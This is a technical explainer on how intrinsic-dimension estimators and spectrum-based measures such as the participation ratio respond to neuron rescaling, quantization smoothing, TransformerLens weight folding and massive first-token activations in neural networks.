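Intrinsic dimension is the dimension of the set on which the points lie, which may be curved. Spectrum-based measures such as the participation ratio count straight directions, so they can overstate the dimension of a curved set. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, so their participation ratio is 2. Their intrinsic dimension is 1, because the angle alone locates any point on the circle.

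Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, describes the activity of hundreds of grid cells, neurons that track a rat's position. The activity mostly stayed within about six linear dimensions, and within those it lay on the surface of a torus (a doughnut shape), which has intrinsic dimension 2.

Multiplying one coordinate by 10 turns the circle into a long ellipse. The participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.02, but the ellipse is still a curve, so its intrinsic dimension is still 1. Rescaling preserves intrinsic dimension, just as it preserves exact rank. But researchers have to estimate intrinsic dimension from a limited number of points, and rescaling can change the estimate.

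### Why rescaling preserves the true dimension

There are several formal definitions of intrinsic dimension. The one that matters most here is the pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use in their main theorem. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random point falls within distance $r$ of $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

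$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\ln\mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r}.$$

For points spread evenly over a unit square, the probability is $\pi r^2$ for small $r$. Its logarithm is $\ln\pi+2\ln r$, and dividing by $\ln r$ gives 2 as $r$ goes to 0. For the circle, the probability is about $r/\pi$ and the limit is 1. The dimension is the exponent of $r$, and constant factors such as $\pi$ don't affect it.

Now rescale the neurons by factors between $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$, all positive. Every distance changes by a factor in the same range:

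$$d_{\min}\lVert x-y\rVert\;\le\;\lVert Dx-Dy\rVert\;\le\;d_{\max}\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

After rescaling, a ball of radius $r$ around $Dx$ therefore contains every point that was within $r/d_{\max}$ of $x$, and no point that was farther away than $r/d_{\min}$. Its probability lies between $\mu(B(x,r/d_{\max}))$ and $\mu(B(x,r/d_{\min}))$. Dividing $r$ by a constant subtracts a constant from $\ln r$, which becomes negligible relative to $\ln r$ as $r$ shrinks. Both bounds give the original dimension, so the rescaled set has the same dimension. The argument works for any map that changes distances by factors bounded above and away from zero, including any invertible matrix.

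The proof needs $r$ to shrink to zero. With a finite sample, $r$ can't usefully be smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbor.

### How TwoNN turns distances into a dimension

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. Suppose the points lie on a $d$-dimensional set, with constant density $\rho$ around a given point. A ball of radius $r$ has volume $\omega r^d$, where $\omega$ depends only on $d$.

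Let $V_1=\omega r_1^d$ be the volume of the ball that reaches the first neighbor, and $V_2=\omega(r_2^d-r_1^d)$ the volume of the shell between the first and second neighbors. If the points are scattered at random, a region of volume $v$ is empty with probability $e^{-\rho v}$. So $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent, and both have an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$. The probability that the shell is more than $t$ times as large as the ball is

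$$P(V_2>tV_1)=\int_0^\infty \rho e^{-\rho v}\,e^{-\rho tv}\,dv=\frac{1}{1+t}.$$

The density has dropped out. In terms of the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$, the volume ratio $V_2/V_1$ equals $\mu^d-1$. Setting $t=m^d-1$ gives

$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d}.$$

This means that $\ln\mu$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. Averaging it over all $N$ points and inverting the result gives the estimate:

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln\mu_i}.$$

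The average of $\ln\mu$ is 1 in one dimension and 0.05 in 20 dimensions, where the second neighbor is typically only a few percent farther away than the first. The estimated dimension is therefore high when the first and second neighbors are at nearly equal distances.

If every neuron is rescaled by the same factor $c$, then $r_1$ and $r_2$ become $cr_1$ and $cr_2$, and $c$ cancels in the ratio. Unequal factors usually change the ratio, because the first and second neighbors usually lie in different directions. Unequal factors can also change which points are the nearest neighbors.

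Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of $\ln\mu$ instead of averaging, and discard the 10 percent of points with the largest ratios. On one dataset with extreme outliers and a true dimension of 20, the estimate was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the discarded ones.

The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel extends the idea to $k$ neighbors. With $r_i$ as the distance to the $i$-th neighbor, the estimate at one point is

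$$\hat d=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_i}\right]^{-1}.$$

With $k=2$ and the inverses averaged over points, this is TwoNN. Denti, Doimo and colleagues proposed Gride in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021). Gride can compare more distant neighbors, such as the second with the fourth or the 32nd with the 64th, which makes it more robust to noise and gives an estimate for each range of distances. The newer L2N2 estimator, from *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), also averages a function of distance ratios. Rescaling all neurons by the same factor leaves these estimates unchanged because the factor cancels in the ratios, but rescaling them by different factors can change the estimates.

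### A square stretched along one side

If $N$ points are scattered uniformly over a unit square and one coordinate is multiplied by $s$, they occupy a strip of length $s$ and width 1, which is still two-dimensional. When the points are dense enough, most of them have their nearest neighbors within a small disc that fits inside the strip, so the estimate is about 2. But the spacing along the strip is about $s/N$, which is much greater than the strip's width once $s$ is well above $N$. Nearest neighbors then lie almost entirely in the direction of the strip's length, and the estimate approaches 1.

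To find the values in between, let $D(r)$ be the percentage by which the expected number of points within distance $r$ grows when $r$ grows by 1 percent. It is 2 while the disc fits inside the strip, and falls toward 1 once the disc is much wider than the strip. For randomly scattered points, the average of $\ln\mu$ equals the average of $1/D(r_1)$. TwoNN therefore measures the dimension that the cloud has at the distance of the first neighbor. For 1,000 points, integrating numerically gives these expected values, around which individual samples vary by a few percent:

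| Stretch $s$ | TwoNN estimate | Participation ratio | True dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2 |

TwoNN is much less sensitive to this stretch than the participation ratio, which is already almost 1 at a stretch of 10. More data also reduces the effect. At $s=1{,}000$, raising the number of points from 1,000 to 100,000 would bring the TwoNN estimate back to 1.97. An estimator that uses $k$ neighbors depends on points farther away, so its estimate starts to fall at a smaller stretch, roughly $N/k$.

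Even a factor of 10 is enough to lower the estimate substantially if it applies to many neurons. Stretching ten sides of a 20-dimensional box from length 1 to length 10 gives the box a volume of 10 billion. A 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a volume of only 0.026, so the box would need nearly 400 billion points for the average point to have one neighbor within a distance of 1. With 10,000 points, the nearest neighbor is almost 4 away, the ten short sides contribute little to that distance, and the estimate is much closer to 10 than to 20. Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation would undo the stretch in both examples, where the neurons are independent.

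Facco and colleagues use this dependence on distance. In one test they took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added a little noise in 20 other directions. Random subsets of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. Larger subsets gave higher estimates because neighbors were close enough for the noise to matter. They recommend computing the estimate for subsets of many sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. That constant value gives the number of directions with substantial variation.

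That procedure doesn't solve the neuron-scale problem, because rescaling changes which directions have substantial variation. The noise in the example had a spread of 0.0001 or 0.0002. If each noisy direction were a ReLU neuron, a function-preserving rescaling by 10,000 would make the noise as wide as the plane, and the estimate would no longer be stable at 2.

### New neighbors do not imply a new dimension

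Cain's experiments show that changes that preserve a trained network's function can easily change which inputs are nearest neighbors. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 had a neighbor overlap of 0.72, the same as the digit classifier described earlier. Cain then varied the inserted matrix's condition number, its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest. At a condition number of 20, the overlap on CIFAR-10 was about 0.63, and 37 percent of the images had a different nearest neighbor.

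The overlap is the number of shared neighbors divided by the number of distinct points in the two sets combined. If two sets of ten share eight points, they contain twelve distinct points, and the overlap is 0.67. An overlap of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbors stayed the same, so about 16 percent of them changed, not roughly 28 percent as Cain states.

These results are only indirect evidence about dimension, which Cain didn't measure. He used general invertible matrices, which mix neurons, and he ranked neighbors by the angle between activation vectors, while TwoNN uses ordinary distance. More importantly, points can get new nearest neighbors without changing the TwoNN estimate, because the estimate depends on the ratios of neighbor distances, which the overlap doesn't measure. For example, stretching the square by 10 replaces many of its points' nearest neighbors but lowers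 the estimate only from 1.98 to 1.97.

### The rise and fall across layers

Nearest-neighbor estimates often rise in a network's early or middle layers and fall later. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers of all six language models it examined. According to *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026), researchers have interpreted such a peak as a sign of a phase in which the model integrates abstract linguistic information.

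Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, computed TwoNN estimates across the layers of ESM-2, a family of transformers trained on protein sequences. The estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in models of increasing size, then fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers. Those low values are close to the 6 to 12 that Facco's group had obtained by comparing protein sequences directly. The layers after the peak were also the most useful for finding distantly related proteins, so the profile has practical value regardless of what it measures.

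But the exact numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Valeriani and colleagues took the vectors after the first normalization step in each block and averaged them over the sequence. As discussed under normalization, each coordinate there can be rescaled by its own factor if the next weights compensate, and averaging keeps these factors. An ESM-2 model with different gains could therefore give identical outputs but a different dimension profile.

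### A limit on the true dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these profiles can't show the true intrinsic dimension. A map is Lipschitz if it multiplies distances by at most some fixed constant $L$. Such a map can shrink distances, even to zero. Linear maps, ReLU and pooling are all Lipschitz.

A layer $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't raise the pointwise dimension. It maps every input within distance $r$ of $x$ to within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$ has at least as much probability as the original ball. The probability of a small ball scales as $r^d$, where $d$ is the pointwise dimension, so $d$ can't be larger after the layer than before it. The true dimension therefore never rises through a sequence of such layers.

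The estimates rise anyway, and not only because they mix different kinds of input. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, Schulte and Rügamer found that they also rose for images from a single category. TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator have long been known to give values that are too low in high dimensions. In tests with 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, the error grew rapidly as the dimension increased. A constant bias, which would still allow comparisons between layers, can't make an estimate rise while the true value stays the same or falls.

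The stretched square suggests how that can happen. A box 100,000 long with two other sides of length 1 has a true dimension of 3, but 1,000 points from it give an estimate close to 1. If the next layer removes the long direction, the true dimension falls to 2 and the estimate rises to about 2. Something like this may occur in image networks. *Prune and distill* (2022) found that TwoNN estimates rise and then fall across four visual areas of the rat brain, and noted a similar pattern in deep networks. It cites the conjecture that the early rise in the networks comes from removing low-level information such as brightness and contrast.

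### Which representations the theorem covers

The theorem assumes that each representation is a function of the one before it. This holds for the convolutional networks, where Schulte and Rügamer used the complete output of each layer, but not for the language models, where they used only each prompt's last-token vector. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the last token's vector in one layer isn't a function of its vector in the previous layer alone.

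The dimension of the vector at a single position can rise. Suppose an input has two positions, where the first vector varies along a curve and the second is always the same. The second vector starts with dimension 0, but after one attention layer it depends on the first, so its dimension can be 1. The theorem still holds for the two vectors taken together, because their joint dimension was 1 from the start. In vision transformers, Schulte and Rügamer measured the vector of a special classification token, which is identical for every image before the first block. Its dimension has to rise from 0 if it is to carry any information about the image. The theorem also doesn't cover Valeriani and colleagues' averages over a sequence, because the average in one layer doesn't determine the average in the next.

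For such vectors, the theorem guarantees only that their dimension can't exceed that of the complete input. The dimension can still rise from one layer to the next.

Attention raises another technical issue because its standard form isn't Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. Schulte and Rügamer point out that it is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, which seems enough for practical purposes.

For language models, the paper gives a separate argument that doesn't use the theorem. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so the set of possible prompts is countable. Each layer can therefore produce only countably many vectors. Around any vector that occurs with positive probability, the probability within distance $r$ stays above a fixed positive value as $r$ shrinks, while $\ln r$ goes to minus infinity. The pointwise dimension is therefore 0 in every layer of every language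 model.

This closes the gap for last-token vectors, since a dimension that is always 0 can't rise, but it also makes the true dimension useless for comparing layers or models. Stored images are finite in number too, but Schulte and Rügamer don't apply the argument to them because they regard pixels as approximations to continuous light. Someone could similarly idealize text by treating a very large set of prompts as a continuous cloud at the distances of interest. But that gives up the limit $r\to0$, which the proof that rescaling has no effect requires.

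The usual interpretation is therefore weakest for convolutional networks, where a rising estimate contradicts the theorem. For language models, the zero-dimension result means the estimates cannot be taken literally, but they may still describe something real at larger distances.

### Why the estimates follow the spectrum

Schulte and Rügamer also investigated what the estimates do measure. They ran 10,000 text prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and averaged Gride estimates over six ranges of neighbors. Across layers, these averages closely resembled the spectral entropy, which is the logarithm of the effective rank computed from eigenvalues. Both rose in early layers and fell in later ones, as they also did in the image models tested. They conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how variance is spread over linear directions.

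Other explanations for the changes in the estimates fit less well. The language models had the same width in every layer, so width couldn't cause the changes, and the average angle between vectors varied little. The vectors and the distances between neighbors grew from layer to layer, but multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. The ratios fell toward 1 in the early layers because near and far neighbors moved away by similar amounts. In the convolutional networks, vectors mostly became shorter with depth, yet the estimates rose early on.

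A short calculation supports the link with the spectrum. For two random points from a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance is a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, with weights proportional to the covariance eigenvalues. Its variance divided by its squared mean is

$$\frac{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}=\frac{2}{\text{participation ratio}}.$$

With a participation ratio of 100, most distances are within about 7 percent of their typical value, so neighbor distances are nearly equal and the estimated dimension is high. Unequal neuron scales that lower the participation ratio make distances vary more, which tends to lower the estimate. This applies when neighbor distances are large compared with the cloud's width in its narrow directions, as they usually are in wide layers. With enough data, the estimate approaches the true dimension whatever the participation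 ratio.

The experiments don't test the effect of rescaling. The language-model vectors came from the residual stream, and in Llama and Mistral the normalization steps prevent each coordinate from being rescaled by its own factor. Their profiles are therefore not arbitrary in the way that those of ReLU layers are, but they may still depend heavily on a few coordinates with large values. The match with entropy is a resemblance between curves, and Schulte and Rügamer leave a formal explanation to future work.

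### The Patnaik-Pearson dimension

Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, builds a new measure on the connection between TwoNN and the spectrum. He applies TwoNN to a Gaussian cloud and approximates the distribution of squared distances by a simpler one with the same mean and variance, a method due to the statistician Patnaik. The resulting measure is

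$$\text{PP}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the centered activation matrix. This is the participation ratio of the singular values, discussed earlier.

Rescaling neurons can change the Patnaik-Pearson dimension. In the earlier example of four uncorrelated neurons, multiplying one by 10 lowers it from 4 to $13^2/103=1.64$, while the participation ratio falls to 1.06. If the largest and smallest scale factors differ by a factor of $\kappa$, the Patnaik-Pearson dimension can change by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$, compared with $\kappa^4$ for the participation ratio. Hadfield proves that rotating the cloud, shifting it or multiplying all of it by the same constant doesn't change his measure, but he doesn't claim the same for scaling each neuron separately.

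Hadfield's definition uses standard deviations, but the derivation supports a slightly different formula that uses variances. The squared distance weights each direction by its variance, so Patnaik's approximation leads to the ordinary participation ratio.

Both versions give 2 for a circle, whose intrinsic dimension is 1, so neither estimates intrinsic dimension in that sense. Hadfield gives the example of a cloud of 1,000 points in a plane, with a Patnaik-Pearson dimension of 1.514 and a TwoNN estimate of 1.942. He suggests that his measure describes the cloud as a whole, while TwoNN describes it locally. To give 1.514, the cloud must be about 3.6 times as wide along one axis as along the other, which would make the ordinary participation ratio about 1.15. Stretching the narrow direction by a factor of 3.6 would raise both spectrum measures to 2 and leave the TwoNN estimate almost unchanged.

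## Unequal neuron scales in real models

Engineers sometimes rescale neurons to make a model more efficient to run or its weights easier to analyze, without changing the model's function. Training also produces a few coordinates and tokens with values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In the residual stream, these differences are part of what the model computes, because normalization prevents each coordinate from being rescaled independently without changing the function. Both kinds of inequality can change a participation ratio substantially, but only the rescaling that preserves the function shows that the ratio's value is arbitrary.

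### SmoothQuant's factor for each channel

Quantization makes a model smaller and faster by storing its numbers with fewer bits. With 8-bit integers, the usual method divides the range of a matrix into equal steps of size

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|X|}{127},$$

and rounds every entry to the nearest step. The largest entry sets the step for all the others. According to Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothQuant*, outliers in the activations of large language models are about 100 times larger than most other values. An ordinary coordinate, which they call a channel, is then left with two or three of the 256 available levels.

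The outliers stay in the same few channels for every token, so a separate quantization step for each channel would solve the problem. With this method, the 66-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 69.4 percent on four tasks, compared with 69.5 percent without quantization and 33.1 percent with a single step for the whole matrix. But fast integer hardware can't use the method, because matrix multiplication adds up the channels before their different steps can be corrected for.

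SmoothQuant gets most of the benefit by rescaling the channels beforehand. It divides channel $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the weights that read the channel by the same factor:

$$XW=\big(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\big),\qquad s_j=\frac{(\max|X_j|)^{\alpha}}{(\max|W_j|)^{1-\alpha}}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much of the inequality moves from the activations to the weights. At $\alpha=1$ every activation channel has the same maximum, but the outliers reappear in the weights and accuracy drops. The default of 0.5 gives a channel and its weights the same maximum, $\sqrt{\max|X_j|\max|W_j|}$. Xiao and colleagues used 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has more severe outliers. They estimated the activation maxima from 512 random sentences.

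The division adds no computation when the model runs, because engineers can build it into the preceding layer. The inputs to attention and MLP blocks come from a normalization step, so engineers divide that step's gain $\gamma_j$ by $s_j$. This is the exact rescaling of normalized vectors described earlier.

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated channels. Ninety-nine have variance 1 and a maximum of 1 in some unit, one has 64 times that scale, and all the weight maxima are 1. At the default setting, the large channel's factor is $\sqrt{64}=8$ and the others' factors are 1. The channel's scale falls from 64 to 8 and its variance from 4,096 to 64. The participation ratio was

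$$\frac{(4{,}096+99)^2}{4{,}096^2+99}=1.05,$$

and becomes

$$\frac{(64+99)^2}{64^2+99}=6.3.$$

The model has not changed its output for any input at this point, since the rounding comes later.

| Setting $\alpha$ | Large channel's scale | Its largest weight | Participation ratio | Effective rank on eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change here) | 64 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 (default) | 8 | 8 | 6.3 | 32 |
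| 0.75 | 2.8 | 22.6 | 70 | 92 |
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 100 | 100 |

Someone who measured the layer's dimensionality in the original and smoothed models could report that quantization had increased it sixfold, or 67-fold with the setting used for GLM-130B.

The smoothed activations don't depend on the model's original channel scales. If someone multiplies a channel by $c$ and divides its weights by $c$, the numerator of $s_j$ grows by a factor of $c^{\alpha}$ and the denominator shrinks by a factor of $c^{1-\alpha}$, so $s_j$ grows by a factor of $c$ and cancels the change. Two copies of a network that differ only in their channel scales therefore have the same participation ratio after smoothing with the same $\alpha$ and the same sentences. The ratio still depends on the choice of $\alpha$, which was made to reduce rounding error.

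Smoothing also helps when neuron scales differ less. When all the weight maxima are equal, the default setting replaces every scale with its square root, which halves the spread $t$ of lognormal scales. For uncorrelated channels with $t=1$, this raises the participation ratio from 0.02 to 0.37 of its value with equal scales.

### Cross-layer equalization

Cross-layer equalization is an older method for ReLU networks that sets the factors from the weights alone, so it needs no sample sentences or images. If a neuron's largest incoming weight is $r_{\text{in}}$ and its largest outgoing weight is $r_{\text{out}}$, the method multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by

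$$a=\sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{out}}}{r_{\text{in}}}}$$

and divides the outgoing weights by $a$. Both maxima become $\sqrt{r_{\text{in}}r_{\text{out}}}$. With a largest incoming weight of 4 and a largest outgoing weight of 0.25, for example, $a$ is 0.25, both maxima become 1, and the neuron's activation shrinks to a quarter of its former size. In a deep network, one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until the factors settle.

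Equalization is meant to make the weights easier to round, but it can make the activation scales less equal. For example, suppose two uncorrelated neurons have equal variances and each has a largest incoming weight of 1. If their largest outgoing weights are 1 and 100, equalization multiplies the second neuron's activation by 10, and the participation ratio drops from 2 to 1.02.

### How much engineers use such scalings in 2026

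*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys 200 works up to June 2026. Most competitive research methods for 4-bit models begin with a linear transformation that preserves the function the model computes, but channel scaling is no longer the main transformation used. When both weights and activations have only 4 bits, scaling alone isn't enough, and many methods rotate the activations instead.

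Rescaling channels can change the participation ratio, but rotating them does not, because a rotation leaves the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix unchanged. A suitable rotation of the 100 channels above spreads the large one evenly over all of them, so that every channel has a variance of 41.95 and each pair has a correlation of 0.976 or −0.976. The participation ratio is still 1.05. Equal variances therefore do not show that a layer uses many dimensions.

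Released models vary more than the research in whether they use rotation or channel scaling. Jokar found that the leading mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, use neither on their 4-bit weights. Some developers have also published 4-bit versions of their own models that use either a rotation or AWQ, which scales channels according to the size of their activations.

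SmoothQuant itself is still used as a first step. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it at its default setting of 0.5 before 4-bit quantization for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In their format, 16 or 32 values share one scale, so a single large channel still reduces the precision of the others in its group.

Current software also has to handle these scalings, and the correct method depends on the architecture. Gemma and Qwen3Next store the normalization gain as a weight $w$ and multiply by $1+w$, so a gain of 1.5 is stored as 0.5. Halving that gain to 0.75 requires storing −0.25. Dividing the stored number by 2 by mistake would give a gain of 1.25 and a different function. vLLM's *llmcompressor.modeling.offset_norm* therefore converts these layers to the ordinary form before smoothing and converts them back afterwards.

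A model downloaded in quantized form may have channel scales that the conversion program set, in which case its participation ratio at a normalized layer isn't comparable with the original release's.

### Folding gains into weights in TransformerLens

Researchers who study the inside of language models often load them with a software library called TransformerLens. For years it rewrote the weights of every model it loaded, by default. The project's notes, *further comments*, derive the main step. If $x$ is a normalized vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the gain and bias of the normalization layer, and the next linear map has weights $W$ and bias $b$, then

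$$(x\odot\gamma+\beta)W+b=x\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W\big)+(b+\beta W).$$

The library stores the two expressions in parentheses on the right as the new weights and bias, which leaves a normalization layer with no gain. The notes argue that it never makes sense to treat $\gamma$ and $W$ as separate objects, since only their product affects later layers.

The default changed on April 17, 2026, when *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new way of loading models that leaves the published weights unchanged. Users who want the old processing have to call a function, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* still recommends it for some analyses, including studies of the length of residual-stream vectors. The old loading function still works, so activations can differ in scale even between users of the same version.

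The size of the effect depends on how unequal the gains are. Suppose 100 normalized coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variances. If half have a gain of 1 and half a gain of 3, the next block's input vector has a participation ratio of 61 with the published weights and 100 after folding.

Whether a researcher sees this difference depends on where they record the vector. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py* (2026) has a recording point named "hook_normalized", with a comment that places it on the layer's output. The next line applies the gain and bias. In that older code, the recorded vector therefore never includes the gain, and folding doesn't change it. Folding does change the vector that the attention and MLP blocks receive.

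The old processing also moves the value biases of attention heads into the output bias and, in LayerNorm models, applies the mean correction described earlier to the weights that write to the residual stream. Finally, it centers the final weights so that the scores for all possible next tokens average zero. The scores then differ from the published model's, but the probabilities don't, because centering adds the same number to every score.

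| Recorded activations | Effect of the old default processing | Can the centered spectrum change? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream of a LayerNorm model | Loses the mean of its coordinates | Yes |
| Residual stream of an RMSNorm model | None | No |
| Normalized vector before the gain | None | No |
| Vector that attention and MLP blocks read | Loses the gain and bias | Yes |
| Attention values | Shift by a constant vector | No, but uncentered measures can |
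| MLP neurons | None | No |

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes another option, off by default, that rewrites a head's value and output weights so that the output matrix preserves lengths. The averaged values then have the same nonzero eigenvalues as the head's output in the residual stream. The head's output thus determines which invertible matrix is applied to the values, but the resulting participation ratio is just that of the output.

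### A few dominant coordinates

A model's coordinates can be very unequal even if nobody has rescaled them. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three coordinates out of hundreds often largely determined the measured similarity of words in models such as GPT-2 and BERT. These coordinates were not the ones that mattered most to the model's behavior, and standardizing the coordinates gave more informative similarity scores. Later models have the same problem.

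*Model Internal Sleuthing* counted the principal components needed to explain the variance of residual-stream vectors in 16 models. The counts differed greatly in the middle layers.

| Model | Width | Components for 50% | For 70% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 130 | 794 |
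| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 896 | 2,279 |

Explaining 90 percent of the variance in Pythia-6.9B took 1,952 components in the first layer, one in the middle, and 1,925 at the end. The drop coincided with extremely large coordinates. Activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, while those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stayed around 30 to 40.

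These counts are a poor guide to how much information a layer holds. Halfway through Pythia-6.9B, a small classifier trained on the activations still identified a word's grammatical form (plural or past tense, for example) with 97 percent accuracy and its dictionary form with 82 percent accuracy. Thousands of dictionary forms are possible, so nearly all of the information about them must lie outside the one component that holds 90 percent of the variance.

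The contrast with Llama may also be partly due to which tokens were sampled. The researchers recorded only nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama's software normally puts a special start token before the text, and this token, which has the largest activations, would never be in the sample. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen normally have no such token, so the extreme values fall on the first word, which can be a noun and therefore be sampled. Llama's middle layers also collapse when researchers include the start token.

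### One token that dominates the spectrum

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the low dimension of middle layers to massive activations, usually at the first token. They made a matrix whose rows are the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt, divided its squared singular values by their sum, and computed the entropy of the result. The exponential of this entropy is the effective rank computed from eigenvalues, except that they did not subtract the mean.

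They proved that one long vector is enough to make the entropy low. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $A$, between 0 and 1, measure how well the other vectors line up with the first: it is the average squared cosine of their angles with $x_0$, weighted by squared length. Then the largest singular value satisfies

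$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+AR.$$

The square of the largest singular value is the maximum, over all directions, of the sum of the rows' squared projections onto that direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, the first row contributes $M$ and the other rows together contribute $AR$, so the square of the largest singular value is at least $M + AR$.

Dividing by the total, $M+R$, gives a lower bound on the first direction's share. With $c=M/R$,

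$$p_1\ge p=\frac{c+A}{c+1}.$$

The entropy is greatest when the remaining $1-p$ is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank. This leads to the upper bound

$$H\le-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to the first token's vector. The bounds depend on the first token's length as follows.

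| Length of first token's vector | First direction's share, at least | Stable rank, at most | Effective rank, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 1.0001 | 1.0015 |

Subtracting the mean hardly helps. In the third row of the table, it only lowers the first token's contribution from 10,000 to about 9,900, because the first token is still far from the rest.

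In this case, a single row of the activation matrix is large, and a few of its coordinates account for most of its length. Leaving out that row would remove the effect completely. The outliers that SmoothQuant treats are different because they consist of a few columns that are large for every token.

### The evidence from real models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 math word problems. The entropy fell sharply in the layers where the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. Texts with code, prose and harder mathematics gave similar results. In Pythia-410M, their upper bound on the entropy was loose in the early layers and almost exact in the middle ones, so the first token accounts for practically all of the low entropy in the middle layers.

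They also correlated the change in the length of the first token's vector from one layer to the next with the change in entropy. The correlation averaged −0.9 across the models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Llama 3 8B was an extreme outlier, since its first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate. The correlation is partly expected, because the theorem guarantees that a long enough vector forces the entropy down. The measurements also show that real models cross that threshold, at the same layers where the entropy drops.

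Gemma 7B reaches the same result differently. Its first token's vector has a large norm from the beginning, and the early layers shrink the vectors of the other tokens. The theorem also covers this case, since only the ratio $c$ matters.

The most direct test was an ablation. In Llama 3 8B, this meant removing only what the first MLP block adds to the first token. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, so removing one stage undid only part of the compression.

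It is unclear how many dimensions the ablation restored, because the paper gives these entropies in bits but labels several plots of the same quantity as normalized entropy. If the values are in bits, the ablation raised the effective rank from 1.01 to about 1.3–1.4, which is still nearly one-dimensional. If they are entropies divided by the largest possible value, it raised the effective rank from 1.1 to about 8–14 for a prompt of 200 tokens.

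On either reading, the ablation deletes part of the computation without compensating elsewhere, and it altered how the model's attention heads behave, so it isn't a function-preserving rescaling. It shows that an effective rank can depend almost entirely on one token and a few coordinates, but it gives no reason to think that the same model could be written with a flatter spectrum and produce the same outputs.

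### Whether the compression does real work

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the compression is useful. In their account, a language model first mixes information between tokens, then compresses it in the middle layers, and finally refines it to predict the next token. During the middle phase, many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is called an attention sink. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. The massive activation lets heads stay idle in this way, which keeps the tokens from blending. In the ablated Llama model, the share of heads with an attention sink fell from at least 85 percent to zero.

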